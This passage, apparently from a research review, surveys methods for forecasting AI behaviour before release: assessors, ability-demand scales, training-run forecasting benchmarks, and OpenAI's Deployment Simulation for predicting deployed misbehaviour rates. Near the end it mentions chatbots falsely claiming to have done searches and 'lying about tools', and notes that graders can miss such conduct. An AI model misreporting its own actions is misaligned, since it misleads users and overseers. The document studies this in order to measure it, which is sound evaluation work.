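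Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, call such a predictor an assessor. It estimates

R̂(r | π, μ)

which is the probability of result r when a system with profile π meets a problem μ. The result is usually a correct or incorrect answer, but it could be a harmful one. The profile can be anything that describes the system, such as its size or its scores on earlier tests. Averaging the estimates over many problems gives a forecast for a whole benchmark or for the mix of requests a product will receive. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor.

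### Three known systems and a fourth

The formula doesn't require a system with profile π to exist, so a developer can enter the profile of a planned system and get a probability. How reliable this probability is depends on which profiles the assessor was trained on.

Suppose an assessor has learned from three systems, each tested on thousands of hard problems:

| System | Parameters | Code in training text | Success on hard problems |
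|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 10% | 12% |
| B | 10 billion | 20% | 27% |
| C | 100 billion | 30% | 50% |

The formula σ(s − 2) fits all three if s is the logarithm (base 10) of the parameters in billions. It fits equally well if s is the percentage of code minus 10, divided by 10, because code and size rose together. The developer has three plans for a fourth system, D:

| Plan for D | Forecast from size | Forecast from code |
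|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 25% code | 37% | 38% |
| 30 billion parameters, 10% code | 37% | 12% |
| 1 trillion parameters, 40% code | 73% | 73% |

The first plan continues the pattern of the known systems, so it hardly matters which formula is right. In the second plan, both numbers are within the range of the known systems, but the combination is new, and the forecasts differ by a factor of three. Checking each number separately would not have shown that the second plan requires extrapolation. More test questions wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same three success rates more precisely. The developer needs results from another system in which size and code don't rise together.

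Both formulas assume that the trend continues, so their agreement in the third row is not evidence that it will. A random forest, a common type of assessor that averages many decision trees, can only return averages of the results in its training data, so it would forecast about 50% for the trillion-parameter system.

The usual training methods give a weight of zero to a feature that none of the assessor's known systems had, such as o1's long reasoning. The forecast for D would therefore be the same whether or not D had that feature.

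### What different studies test

Research on assessors uses three kinds of test, and success in one is weak evidence of success in another. In a new-task test, the assessor has many results from the target system and predicts how that system will do on unfamiliar problems. In a few-results test, the system is new to the assessor, which receives the system's answers to a small set of questions. In a description-only test, the assessor receives facts about the system, such as its size, training data and architecture, but none of its results.

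The description-only test is the only one that matches the situation of a developer who has not started training. The new-task test is closer to predicting how a system will behave in a future deployment.

### Matching abilities to demands

An average score is a poor basis for predicting single answers. A model that gets 79.8% on a mathematics test may be almost certain to solve one problem and fail another. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rate what each question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual the question is. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. The work later appeared in *Nature*, as AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* reports, but the figures here are from the 2025 preprint.

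The scales run from 0 to 5 and above, and each step stands for a tenfold change. Level 3 roughly means that a group of 1,000 people would have a 95% chance of including someone who could answer correctly. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels five people had agreed on.

A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for natural sciences. Its accuracy on the questions used for this estimate is 62%. Adding enough copies of the hardest ones would lower the accuracy below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. A system's 18 abilities form its ability profile. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and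 0, because its second ability is too low.

To make the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of 15 language models, using the 19 numbers for each question as inputs. They compared these forests with two assessors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest that received the text as an embedding (a list of numbers summarising its words), and the other was a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They ran new-task tests on all three.

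The measure was AUROC, the probability that the assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher chance than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Question text, read by Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
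| Question text, as an embedding | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The three assessors perform similarly on familiar tasks, and the one using ratings does better only on questions from new sources. The embedding assessor fell below chance on new benchmarks, scoring 0.398 for GPT-4o, because the associations it had learned between words and success no longer held. The ratings also gave more accurate probabilities on new benchmarks, with an average calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual success rates) of 0.037, compared with 0.121 for the fine-tuned Llama. Once the ratings exist, training a forest takes 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a data-centre chip for the Llama assessor.

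Models that reason at length were harder to predict. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

Part of the assessors' success comes from features that have little to do with ability. A forest given only how unusual a question was, how long it would take a person and how easy its answer was to guess still scored 0.742 on familiar tasks, though only 0.644 on new benchmarks.

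### Why single answers remain hard to predict

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results from tests on new tasks. It used the answers of 41 language models to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and combined four ways of turning question text into numbers with three kinds of classifier, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. Most assessors did about as well as guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of around 0.7. The best result was about 0.15 on a skill score that uses the model's average success rate as the baseline.

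The difference from *General Scales* is probably partly due to the questions. Suppose half the questions come from an easy benchmark, where a model succeeds 90% of the time, and half from a hard one, where it succeeds 30% of the time. An assessor that uses only which benchmark a question comes from has an AUROC of 0.81. *General Scales* mixed 20 benchmarks, while *PredictaBoard* used one at a time, so its assessors had to distinguish between questions of much more similar difficulty. The embedding assessor in *General Scales* used the same basic approach and reached 0.805 on familiar tasks.

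*PredictaBoard* also reports the share of questions that an assessor can accept while keeping the model's error rate on them below a limit. The assessor rejects the questions that the model seems likely to get wrong. This measure is more useful to a developer than AUROC. A model with lower average accuracy can score higher on it if its failures are easier to predict. With a 20% limit, some pairs of model and assessor could accept a good share of the questions. The share fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every pair at limits below 5%.

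Pacchiardi and colleagues then applied the same assessors to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 5,761 difficult reasoning questions that the assessors had not been trained on. The shares were lower again, and different pairs performed best. A developer who chose an assessor by its results on familiar questions could therefore have chosen the wrong one. The assessors were simple baselines, meant for other researchers to improve on, and had no access to the models' internal activity.

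### Behavior Forecasters

Assessors can also predict behaviour other than success. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained what they call Behavior Forecasters for models that write out their reasoning before answering. After seeing one prompt with the model's reasoning and answer, the forecaster predicts one of two things:

- rerun consistency, the chance that the model would give the same answer again;
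- counterfactual sensitivity, how much less often it would give that answer if a particular part of the prompt were missing.

Levy and colleagues ran the target model ten times on each prompt to find the true values for training. For sensitivity, they also ran it ten times on each shortened version of the prompt. The forecaster starts as a copy of the target model with an added output layer, and training adjusts all of its parameters. Once trained, it makes each forecast in a single pass through the text.

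For Qwen3.5-2B, the rank correlation between the forecaster's predictions and the actual values was 0.74 for consistency and 0.65 for sensitivity. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same reasoning but not trained on the target model, reached 0.27 and 0.52, and GPT-5.4 did worse on both. Training on one model's behavior evidently helped more here than general ability. Levy and colleagues estimate that the forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power of the other two models.

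These tests used new tasks, and the forecasters' performance depended on how new the task was. For the main target model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster on part of FEVEROUS, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, and left out the claims about numbers. When tested on the claims about numbers without further training, the forecaster had rank correlations of 0.57 for sensitivity and 0.31 for consistency, compared with 0.46 and 0.17 for Claude. Levy and colleagues call this transfer within the same family, meaning a family of related questions rather than related models.

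Transfer to a different dataset was weaker. They trained forecasters on two of three datasets, tested them on the third, then fine-tuned them on the third for up to about 600 steps and tested them again:

| Left-out dataset | Sensitivity: before | After | Consistency: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS (factual claims) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| RuleTaker (logic puzzles) | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
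| TreeCut (mathematics) | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Before fine-tuning, the consistency forecaster was useless on logic puzzles and almost useless on mathematics. A developer who wants forecasts for a new kind of request would therefore have to collect such requests and run the model repeatedly on at least a sample of them.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning contains information about future behaviour that an ordinary reader misses. Their evidence is good for consistency, where removing the reasoning from the forecaster's input lowered the rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.32. For sensitivity, removing it from the best version's input made almost no difference (0.72 and 0.71). The method requires a copy of the target model and an example of its reasoning, so nobody can use it before the model is built.

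### A new system with a few results

Training a separate assessor for every new model requires a large set of results from each. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to avoid this by training one assessor on the results of many models. They described each model to the assessor by its pattern of right and wrong answers on a small reference set of questions. To get forecasts for a new model, a user runs it on the reference set and gives the assessor the resulting pattern.

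They tested this on results from 30 models in a public collection called HELM-Lite, and on 22 reasoning datasets that they ran on OpenAI's models up to an early 2024 version of GPT-4. On questions like those in the training set, the shared assessor did about as well as separate assessors that needed far more results. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods they tried. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, all the assessors did considerably worse and no method was clearly best.

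A new model's total score is easier to predict than its individual answers. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares eight methods for estimating a model's scores on six datasets from its answers to a tenth of the questions. In one test, the predictors' training data included no other model from the target's family, such as Qwen or Llama, and the rank correlation between estimated and actual scores was still between 0.81 and 0.91. The methods differed more in the size of their errors, with a root-mean-square error of 1.9 for the best method and 5.4 for the worst.

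Hu and colleagues' neural network also needs results from the target model, in this case test scores from the first fifth of its training run. A few such results can reveal the effect of an unusual feature of the model's training even if nobody knows what that feature is.

### A system known only by its description

Pacchiardi and colleagues used reference questions partly because they considered it impractical to rely on details of a model's architecture and training data. Developers describe these details in different ways, and many companies don't publish them.

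Details about a model's architecture and training data seem to improve predictions when they are available. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compares predictors that use only the usual scaling-law inputs with predictors that also use these details. Adding the details reduced the average error on every benchmark in the comparison, by about 3% on MathQA, 15% on HumanEval and 28% on LAMBADA. These reductions are relative, so a 28% reduction would lower an error of 10 points to 7.2. Such gains are more informative when the predictor was not trained on results from relatives of the target model, because otherwise the details may only help it identify the model's family.

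*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a description-only test of this stricter kind, with the target models' whole families left out of the fit. Its method explains benchmark scores by a few underlying skills that grow with scale. Its average error was about the same as that of Sloth, an earlier scaling law, and slightly larger than that of a simple formula based on training compute with an adjustment for each family. The main advantage of the skills is therefore that people can interpret them. It is unclear how much the family adjustment can help with a family left out of the fit, since the formula must use some default value for it.

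A description of a system can omit what determines its score. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) fits a formula to mathematics scores for 768 model-language pairs, describing each model by its size and each language by several features. When the formula predicts scores in a language left out of the fit, the typical error for a given model is 5.98 points. But it predicted 75% for Apertus-70B in English, and the model scored 23%. This is a new-task test, so the fit included the same model's scores in other languages. A forecast from the description alone would have had even less information.

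The language features explained 92% of the variation between languages that size alone did not explain, but only 23% of the variation specific to a particular model in a particular language. The formula is therefore much better at identifying difficult languages than at identifying which model will have trouble with which language.

In *General Scales*, Zhou and colleagues find that knowledge abilities depend mainly on a model's size, while training to reason at length raises reasoning abilities even in fairly small models. A developer could also forecast each ability from smaller models made by the same recipe, then compare the resulting ability profile with the demands of a planned use. Errors in the forecast would carry over into the comparison. For example, under the standard test-taking formula with a sharpness of 1, a forecast ability of 4 implies a 73% success rate at demand level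 3. If the real ability is 3.5, the rate will be 62%.

Zhou and colleagues also trained one forest on all 15 models, identifying each model only by a label. It did about as well as the separate forests, but a label gives it no information about a model outside those 15. The researchers suggest replacing the label with a description of the model, and leave this to future work.

Such an assessor also has less to learn from than the number of test results suggests. The 15 models in *General Scales* each answered 16,108 questions, giving about 240,000 results, but they belong to only three families. Models in one family share much of their recipe, so adding another size of Llama does little to show the effect of a different architecture or reward. A developer knows its own recipes in full, but its assessor needs equally full descriptions of other companies' models to learn what a different recipe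 would do.

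## Language models as forecasters of training runs and test scores

Unlike an assessor, a language model can read a system description in any form, including training code, and it has already learned from a large body of research on how models train. This might let it make predictions about a system that has no test results yet. But its successes are hard to interpret, because its training text may have included the result it is predicting, or that of a nearly identical system.

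### The rest of a training run

In the TEA LEAVES benchmark, Zhao and colleagues ask forecasters to predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth, along with its settings, description and code. The benchmark has 682 runs, including 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mostly in large, well-documented projects. The other 232 are "community runs", which 184 authors uploaded to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

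Zhao and colleagues compared 11 language models with several other kinds of predictor. One of these, LC-PFN, is a neural network trained on artificial learning curves, and it sees nothing but the observed part of the curve. Another, NCPL, is a small language model that they retrained on the settings and curves of other runs. The table gives each predictor's skill, with the last observed value as the baseline:

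| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| NCPL | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.17 |

The language models' lead is small on loss curves. With pretraining and fine-tuning pooled, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66 and LC-PFN 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance. Most loss curves are smooth enough that a predictor can extend them without any information about the experiment. Reward curves are much noisier, and Claude Opus 5 had a skill of 0.43 on them, compared with 0.13 for LC-PFN.

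To keep a few runs from dominating the score, Zhao and colleagues divide the forecast's error on each run by the baseline's error and take the geometric mean of these ratios. Skill is 1 minus this mean, so a skill of 0.43 doesn't mean that the total error was 43% lower. Suppose the baseline's error is 0.20 on each of two runs, and the forecast's errors are 0.05 and 0.30. The ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, which gives a skill of 0.39, although the total error is only 12.5% lower.

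A model that forecasts losses well may forecast rewards badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but had a skill of −0.15 on reinforcement learning, because it kept predicting further improvement. In about half of its forecasts, the median went outside the range of values the run ever reached. GPT-5.6 Sol was better calibrated, and its 80% intervals contained 85% of the later values in these runs.

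Every predictor did worse on the community runs. The logs for these runs were sparse, with a median of 7 recorded values behind each point shown to the forecaster, compared with 59 for the other runs. Even a smooth curve fitted with hindsight matched the community results less closely. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the better logs to the same density and added similar noise, they reproduced 95% of this gap in fit. Poor documentation doesn't seem to explain the worse predictions, since adding or deleting details in the descriptions hardly changed the errors.

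### What the models get from the description

The description and code raised Claude Opus 5's forecasting skill on reinforcement learning runs from 0.33 to 0.43 but lowered it by 0.19 on fine-tuning runs. They helped most when the start of the curve was misleading. Many developers begin a run with a warmup, during which they gradually raise the learning rate, so a flat curve at that stage doesn't mean the model has stopped learning. In pretraining runs where warmup took up at least half of the observed part of the curve, the extra information cut Claude's error by about a third.

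In a further test on 100 runs, Zhao and colleagues replaced each run's description with that of a different run from the same source. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about as accurate as before. The model seems to have used the description mainly to recognise the kind of run, rather than to work out the effect of that run's settings.

Some models can recognise the effects of a run's settings in a finished curve but can't forecast those effects accurately enough to tell runs apart. Zhao and colleagues showed nine models two completed curves from the same sweep, a group of runs in which researchers vary a few settings, such as the learning rate or the model's size. The models also saw the two sets of settings and had to say which produced which curve. Five were right 82% to 86% of the time, while three did no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also forecast the curves from the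 first fifth of each run. When the researchers matched each actual curve to the closer forecast, the matches were right only 49% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47% for Claude Opus 5.

### Before the first training step

A developer who hasn't started training has no part of the curve. Zhao and colleagues tested this case on 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs, and then showed the models more and more of the same runs. The table gives the errors as multiples of the error from repeating the value at 20% of the run:

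| Share of the run seen | Repeating the last value | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 2% | 5.99 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 1.77 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Given only the configuration, both models made worse forecasts than simply repeating the value at 20% of the run, which is a demanding baseline for a forecast made before training. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast was still better than repeating the value at 10% of the run. The average curve of training runs of the same stage and source had an error of 1.53. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than that, and Claude did slightly worse.

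The models mostly got the level of the loss wrong. Loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so two equally good models can have quite different losses. A forecaster needs results from similar runs to know what level to expect. The models were much better at ranking runs by their final loss. On a separate set of 100 runs in five groups of 20, the rank correlation between GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts and the actual final losses was between 0.61 and 0.82 within each group. Some of this ranking is probably easy, because many of the sweeps vary model size or training length, and larger models trained for longer usually end with a lower loss.

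The developer of the search chatbot could therefore get a useful ranking of several training plans from GPT-5.6 Sol. To predict the loss itself, scaling laws fitted to the developer's own small models would work better, because those models are trained on the same text and tokens.

### The value of similar runs

A trained predictor can depend heavily on data from systems similar to its target. NCPL's skill on loss curves was 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep as the test run, but fell to 0.28 when Zhao and colleagues removed that sweep. The higher score measures interpolation between runs that differ in a setting or two, which is much easier than predicting a run from an unfamiliar sweep.

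The fall is real but probably smaller than the figure of 0.28 implies. Removing everything from the test run's source gave a higher figure, 0.46, even though it should make the task harder. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of this difference to random variation between training runs of NCPL itself. After they averaged out some of that variation, the two figures were 0.37 and 0.39.

A simpler predictor shows the same dependence. It finds the five training runs whose early curves are most similar and averages what happened next, and its skill fell from 0.85 to 0.57 without the test run's sweep. In one group, all 100 fine-tuning runs came from a single sweep. The predictor's average error on them was 0.004 with the sweep and 0.214 without it, while repeating the last value gave 0.097. (Only two related training runs remained once the sweep was gone, so this is an extreme case.)

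Language models also forecast a run better when shown similar past runs. Zhao and colleagues built a database of 1,726 past runs. For each of about 125 questions, they added to the prompt the complete curves of the three runs with the most similar settings, excluding runs from the test run's own sweep. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. A database of only 17 runs cut it by 10%, which could be chance, and three runs picked at random hardly helped. A different search method cut the error by 42% with the test run's own sweep excluded and by 81% with it available.

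The gain came more from the past runs than from the language model's general knowledge. Given the same three runs, FT-PFN, a numerical predictor that takes curves and settings as input, had a skill of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer with good records of its earlier runs may not need a language model to make predictions from them.

Another option is to train a forecaster. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter language model on 918 public runs, and it matched Claude Opus 5 at predicting loss curves, although about half of those runs were related in some way to a test run. Even their 9-billion-parameter version predicted rewards less accurately than repeating the last value would, and its skill fell further as they added more public runs.

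Giving the models tools helped much less than giving them similar runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could open the files and run Python for up to twenty turns, and in one version they could also search the literature and public code. Claude's skill on fine-tuning rose by 0.09, or by 0.11 with search. Its other changes were small, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. The models had more time to analyse the run, but apparently no new evidence about how similar runs turn out. Each forecast cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single call.

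### Runs that fail

The scores on loss and reward curves exclude runs that broke down, for example because the reward collapsed or the loss jumped and never recovered. A warning of such failures would help a developer more than a slightly better forecast of a healthy run. Zhao and colleagues collected 100 failed runs, paired each with two healthy runs from the same source, and checked each run up to four times, using only its log up to that point.

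Zhao and colleagues set every monitor to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. A threshold on a single logged quantity caught the most failures, 51%, but they had used that same quantity to label 38 of the failures. The best of the other monitors, a set of decision trees that used statistics of the curve, caught 41%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the language models, caught 36%.

Stopping every run that sets off an alarm would waste more training than it saved. In this sample, the trees raised 41 correct alarms and 41 false ones. Stopping at each alarm would have saved an average of 20% of the budget per failed run and lost 17% per healthy run, and there were twice as many healthy runs as failed ones. Failures are usually rarer than that. If one run in twenty failed, only about one alarm in ten would be correct. An alarm could still prompt a person to inspect the run's outputs and saved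 checkpoints, which may show problems that the log does not.

### Choosing which runs to continue

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts would improve decisions. In one pilot, they trained a 124-million-parameter model 72 times, varying the learning rate, the schedule at the end of training and the random seed. In half of the runs, a change in the code took effect after step 150 and froze the numbers that represent each token. The observed curves covered only the first fifth of training, before the freeze, so they didn't show its effect.

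Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs that differed only in whether part of the model was frozen, meaning that it stopped learning. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the time was right for 46% of the pairs. Because all 36 pairs tested the same change, the result is closer to one correct answer than to 36, and an expert would also expect freezing to make a model worse. The size of the effect is harder to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual rise was 0.116. Claude was right on 73% of the 33 pairs that differed in the final schedule.

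The other pilot replayed ten pretraining sweeps from two projects. A developer would train every run a fifth of the way, then finish only the most promising ones. For a sweep of eight runs, this takes 30% of the compute needed to train them all if the developer finishes one, 40% for two, and 60% for four.

If the developer followed GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts and finished one run per sweep, the gap between its final loss and the best available would average at most 1% of the range of losses in the sweep. To do as well by keeping whichever runs were ahead, the developer would have to finish a quarter of the runs in one project and half in the other. Following the forecasts would therefore take 33.5% and 42.6% less training, respectively. But following them brought no improvement on the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sweeps. This isn't surprising for reinforcement learning, because rewards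 are hard to forecast. The fine-tuning result shows that a good skill score doesn't guarantee better choices, since a forecaster can predict the general shape of every curve and still misjudge which run will finish best.

Zhao and colleagues then tried the same approach on AI agents that do research, forecasting how an agent's best score so far would change during its run. For a single run, no forecaster did better than assuming the score would stay at its last value, because these scores stay flat for long periods and then jump. But when GPT-5.6 Sol was given the first fifth of every run on a task, its ranking of tasks by remaining improvement had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.54 for the best other predictor. With only a description of the task, the models' errors were four to five times as large.

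### Test scores from a description alone

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked language models to forecast test scores without giving them any results. The forecaster reads a description of a test, including the kind of question, the source of the data, the scoring rule and the prompt, and predicts a particular model's score on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers collected 2,290 such descriptions and scores from published papers into the PRECOG dataset. A language model wrote the descriptions and removed the names of the tests and all results.

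On papers from 2025, GPT-5's forecasts missed by an average of 14.6 points. Always guessing the average score of the whole set would miss by 23.0, so GPT-5's skill was 0.37. If it forecasts 60, the actual score is therefore typically between about 45 and 75. That is accurate enough to identify a planned test that will be far too easy or too hard, but not to choose between two similar models. When GPT-5 reported high confidence, its error was as low as 9.9 points.

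Six graduate students and a professor also made 20 forecasts each from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 and 21.7 for guessing the average. They had two or three minutes per forecast and couldn't look anything up, so they might have done better with more time or practice.

Park and colleagues took precautions against leakage, which occurs when the forecaster has access to the answer. The 2025 papers appeared after the forecasters' training data cut-off, and GPT-5's error on them was almost the same as on papers from 2023 and 2024. In an audit, GPT-5's built-in web search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so the researchers replaced it with a search tool that excluded them. With this tool, the error fell only from 14.7 to 14.0.

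The strictest test used papers on the day they came out, before search engines had indexed them. On 79 results from September 2025, GPT-5's error was 15.0 without web search and 14.0 with it, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. The papers were too new to be in GPT-5's training data, although some may have repeated scores from earlier papers.

In one example of how a developer might use such forecasts, Park and colleagues gave GPT-5 a description of a multiple-choice test with 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 options per question. GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would score 86%, 70%, 65%, 62% and 60%, respectively. GPT-4o actually scored 72.6% with 10 options. The 10-option version came out in 2024, so its result may have been in GPT-5's training data, but results for the other versions probably were not.

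In PRECOG, however, only the tests are new. Every score belongs to GPT-4 or GPT-4o, whose abilities thousands of papers had already described. GPT-5's predictions were slightly less accurate for GPT-4o, the newer model (an error of 15.2, against 13.9 for GPT-4), perhaps because fewer GPT-4o results were available to it. The experiment is therefore closer to predicting how a familiar model will behave in a future deployment than to predicting the behavior of a model that has not yet been trained.

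### Which research idea will win

Developers of a new system often have to choose between two methods. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model can predict the better method from descriptions. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked the language model which had done better on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it search papers published before June 2024, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was more recent.

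This system was right on 77% of the pairs. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got 51.9%, and reasoning models such as o3 did about as well. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, so the unmodified models may have had some predictive ability, although the researchers describe these models' results as no better than random guessing.

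To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs on five topics in language research and recruited five specialists for each topic. The system was right on 29 pairs, and the majority of the specialists were right on 22. Counting only the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the human score to 27. With so few pairs, this is at most suggestive evidence that the system beats experts. The specialists' majority score was no better than a coin toss, which shows how hard the task is.

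The most important test used unpublished ideas. An earlier study had paid researchers to carry out 35 ideas, about half of them from an AI system, and the researchers spent an average of over 100 hours on each. The fine-tuned system correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 usable cases (63.6%). The system can't have memorized the results, but its score could be luck, since random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

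A model could also do well by picking up on superficial differences between the descriptions. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose such differences, such as one idea being more specialised than the other, and tested 289 of them. The system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the difference pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. It therefore relied partly on these differences, or on real advantages that go with them, but would have done reasonably well without the differences.

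*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports nearly the same accuracy with a much smaller model. Mule and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on idea pairs from public leaderboards, and it was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. But they split each leaderboard's ideas into training and test sets at random within periods of about a year, so the model had often trained on other ideas from the same leaderboard and period as the test ideas. This resembles NCPL's test with the sweep included, so the 77.1% is weak evidence of how well the model would predict later research. Mule and colleagues report that the ability also transferred to leaderboards outside language research and to Wen and colleagues' test pairs.

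### Recall and new designs

Simple recall of published results probably explains little of the models' success on recent tests. Zhao and colleagues found 129 training runs created after the main experiments had begun, probably too recently to be in the models' training data. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both had a skill of 0.74 on these runs, no lower than on the older ones. In the community set, newer runs were not noticeably harder to forecast either, although that comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

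The models may still rely heavily on having read about similar systems. This is a legitimate way to forecast, and human experts do it too, but it helps less as the target system becomes less familiar. Decision trees trained on past runs did slightly better than either language model on the 129 new runs, with a skill of 0.76. The new runs were evidently similar enough to past ones to be predicted without understanding them.

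Better evidence of understanding comes from some runs in a public competition to train a small model as fast as possible. The runs differed in their implementation of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or the training schedule. Zhao and colleagues asked models to match two curves to two runs. With only the list of settings, every model performed at chance. Given the differences between the two training scripts, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 88% of the time. A developer who wants a forecast for a new design should therefore supply the code as well as the settings. However, this test involved recognising finished curves, which the models do better than forecasting.

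Most of the new ideas in Wen and colleagues' pairs also recombine familiar parts, so they designed their search tool to look up each part of an idea separately. The results are evidence that language models have some ability to predict how new combinations will perform, but weaker evidence that they could do the same for a design as new as o1 was.

The accuracy of these forecasts also depends on what researchers choose to publish. Zhao and colleagues point out that the models did worst on rewards and failed runs, the outcomes that researchers write up least often. Unwanted behaviour may also be under-reported, which would help to explain Claude Opus 5.5's weak forecasts of spillover between traits. For example, few papers report how often a change in the reward made a chatbot claim to have done searches it hadn't, so a language model has little to draw on when a developer asks it to predict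 this.

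## Forecasts of deployed behaviour made before release

Once the chatbot with the search bonus exists, its developer can run it on messages that users sent to the previous chatbot and count the false reports, instead of relying on other researchers' published work about rewards. The remaining uncertainty is how people will use the new chatbot.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from a method of this kind, Deployment Simulation, which the company published in June 2026. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the developer takes five steps:

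1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the current model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies it flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
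5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The method predicts only what the grader will flag. A grader that misses half of all false search reports will probably miss about half both before and after release, so the forecast could look accurate while the predicted and measured rates are both far too low.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, forecasting each model's behaviour from conversations with the one before it. They tracked 20 categories, 11 for content such as harassment or encouragement of delusions and 9 for conduct such as lying about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, while those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were back-tests. The data exclude business accounts,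 conversations with attached files, and all use through other companies' software.

### One rate in numbers

GPT-5.2 produced hateful content in 17.9 of every 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.4 answered the same users' messages before release, the grader flagged 25.1 replies per 100,000, which served as the forecast. After release, the grader flagged 39.0 per 100,000. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6, and GPT-5.2's rate would have been too low by a factor of 2.2. The forecast's error was 13.9 per 100,000, which is 34% smaller than the 21.1 error from using GPT-5.2's rate (a skill of 0.34).

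Chance can't explain an error of that size. In a replay of 200,000 conversations, a rate of 25.1 per 100,000 amounts to about 50 flagged replies. Random variation would typically change that count by about 7, or 3.5 per 100,000.

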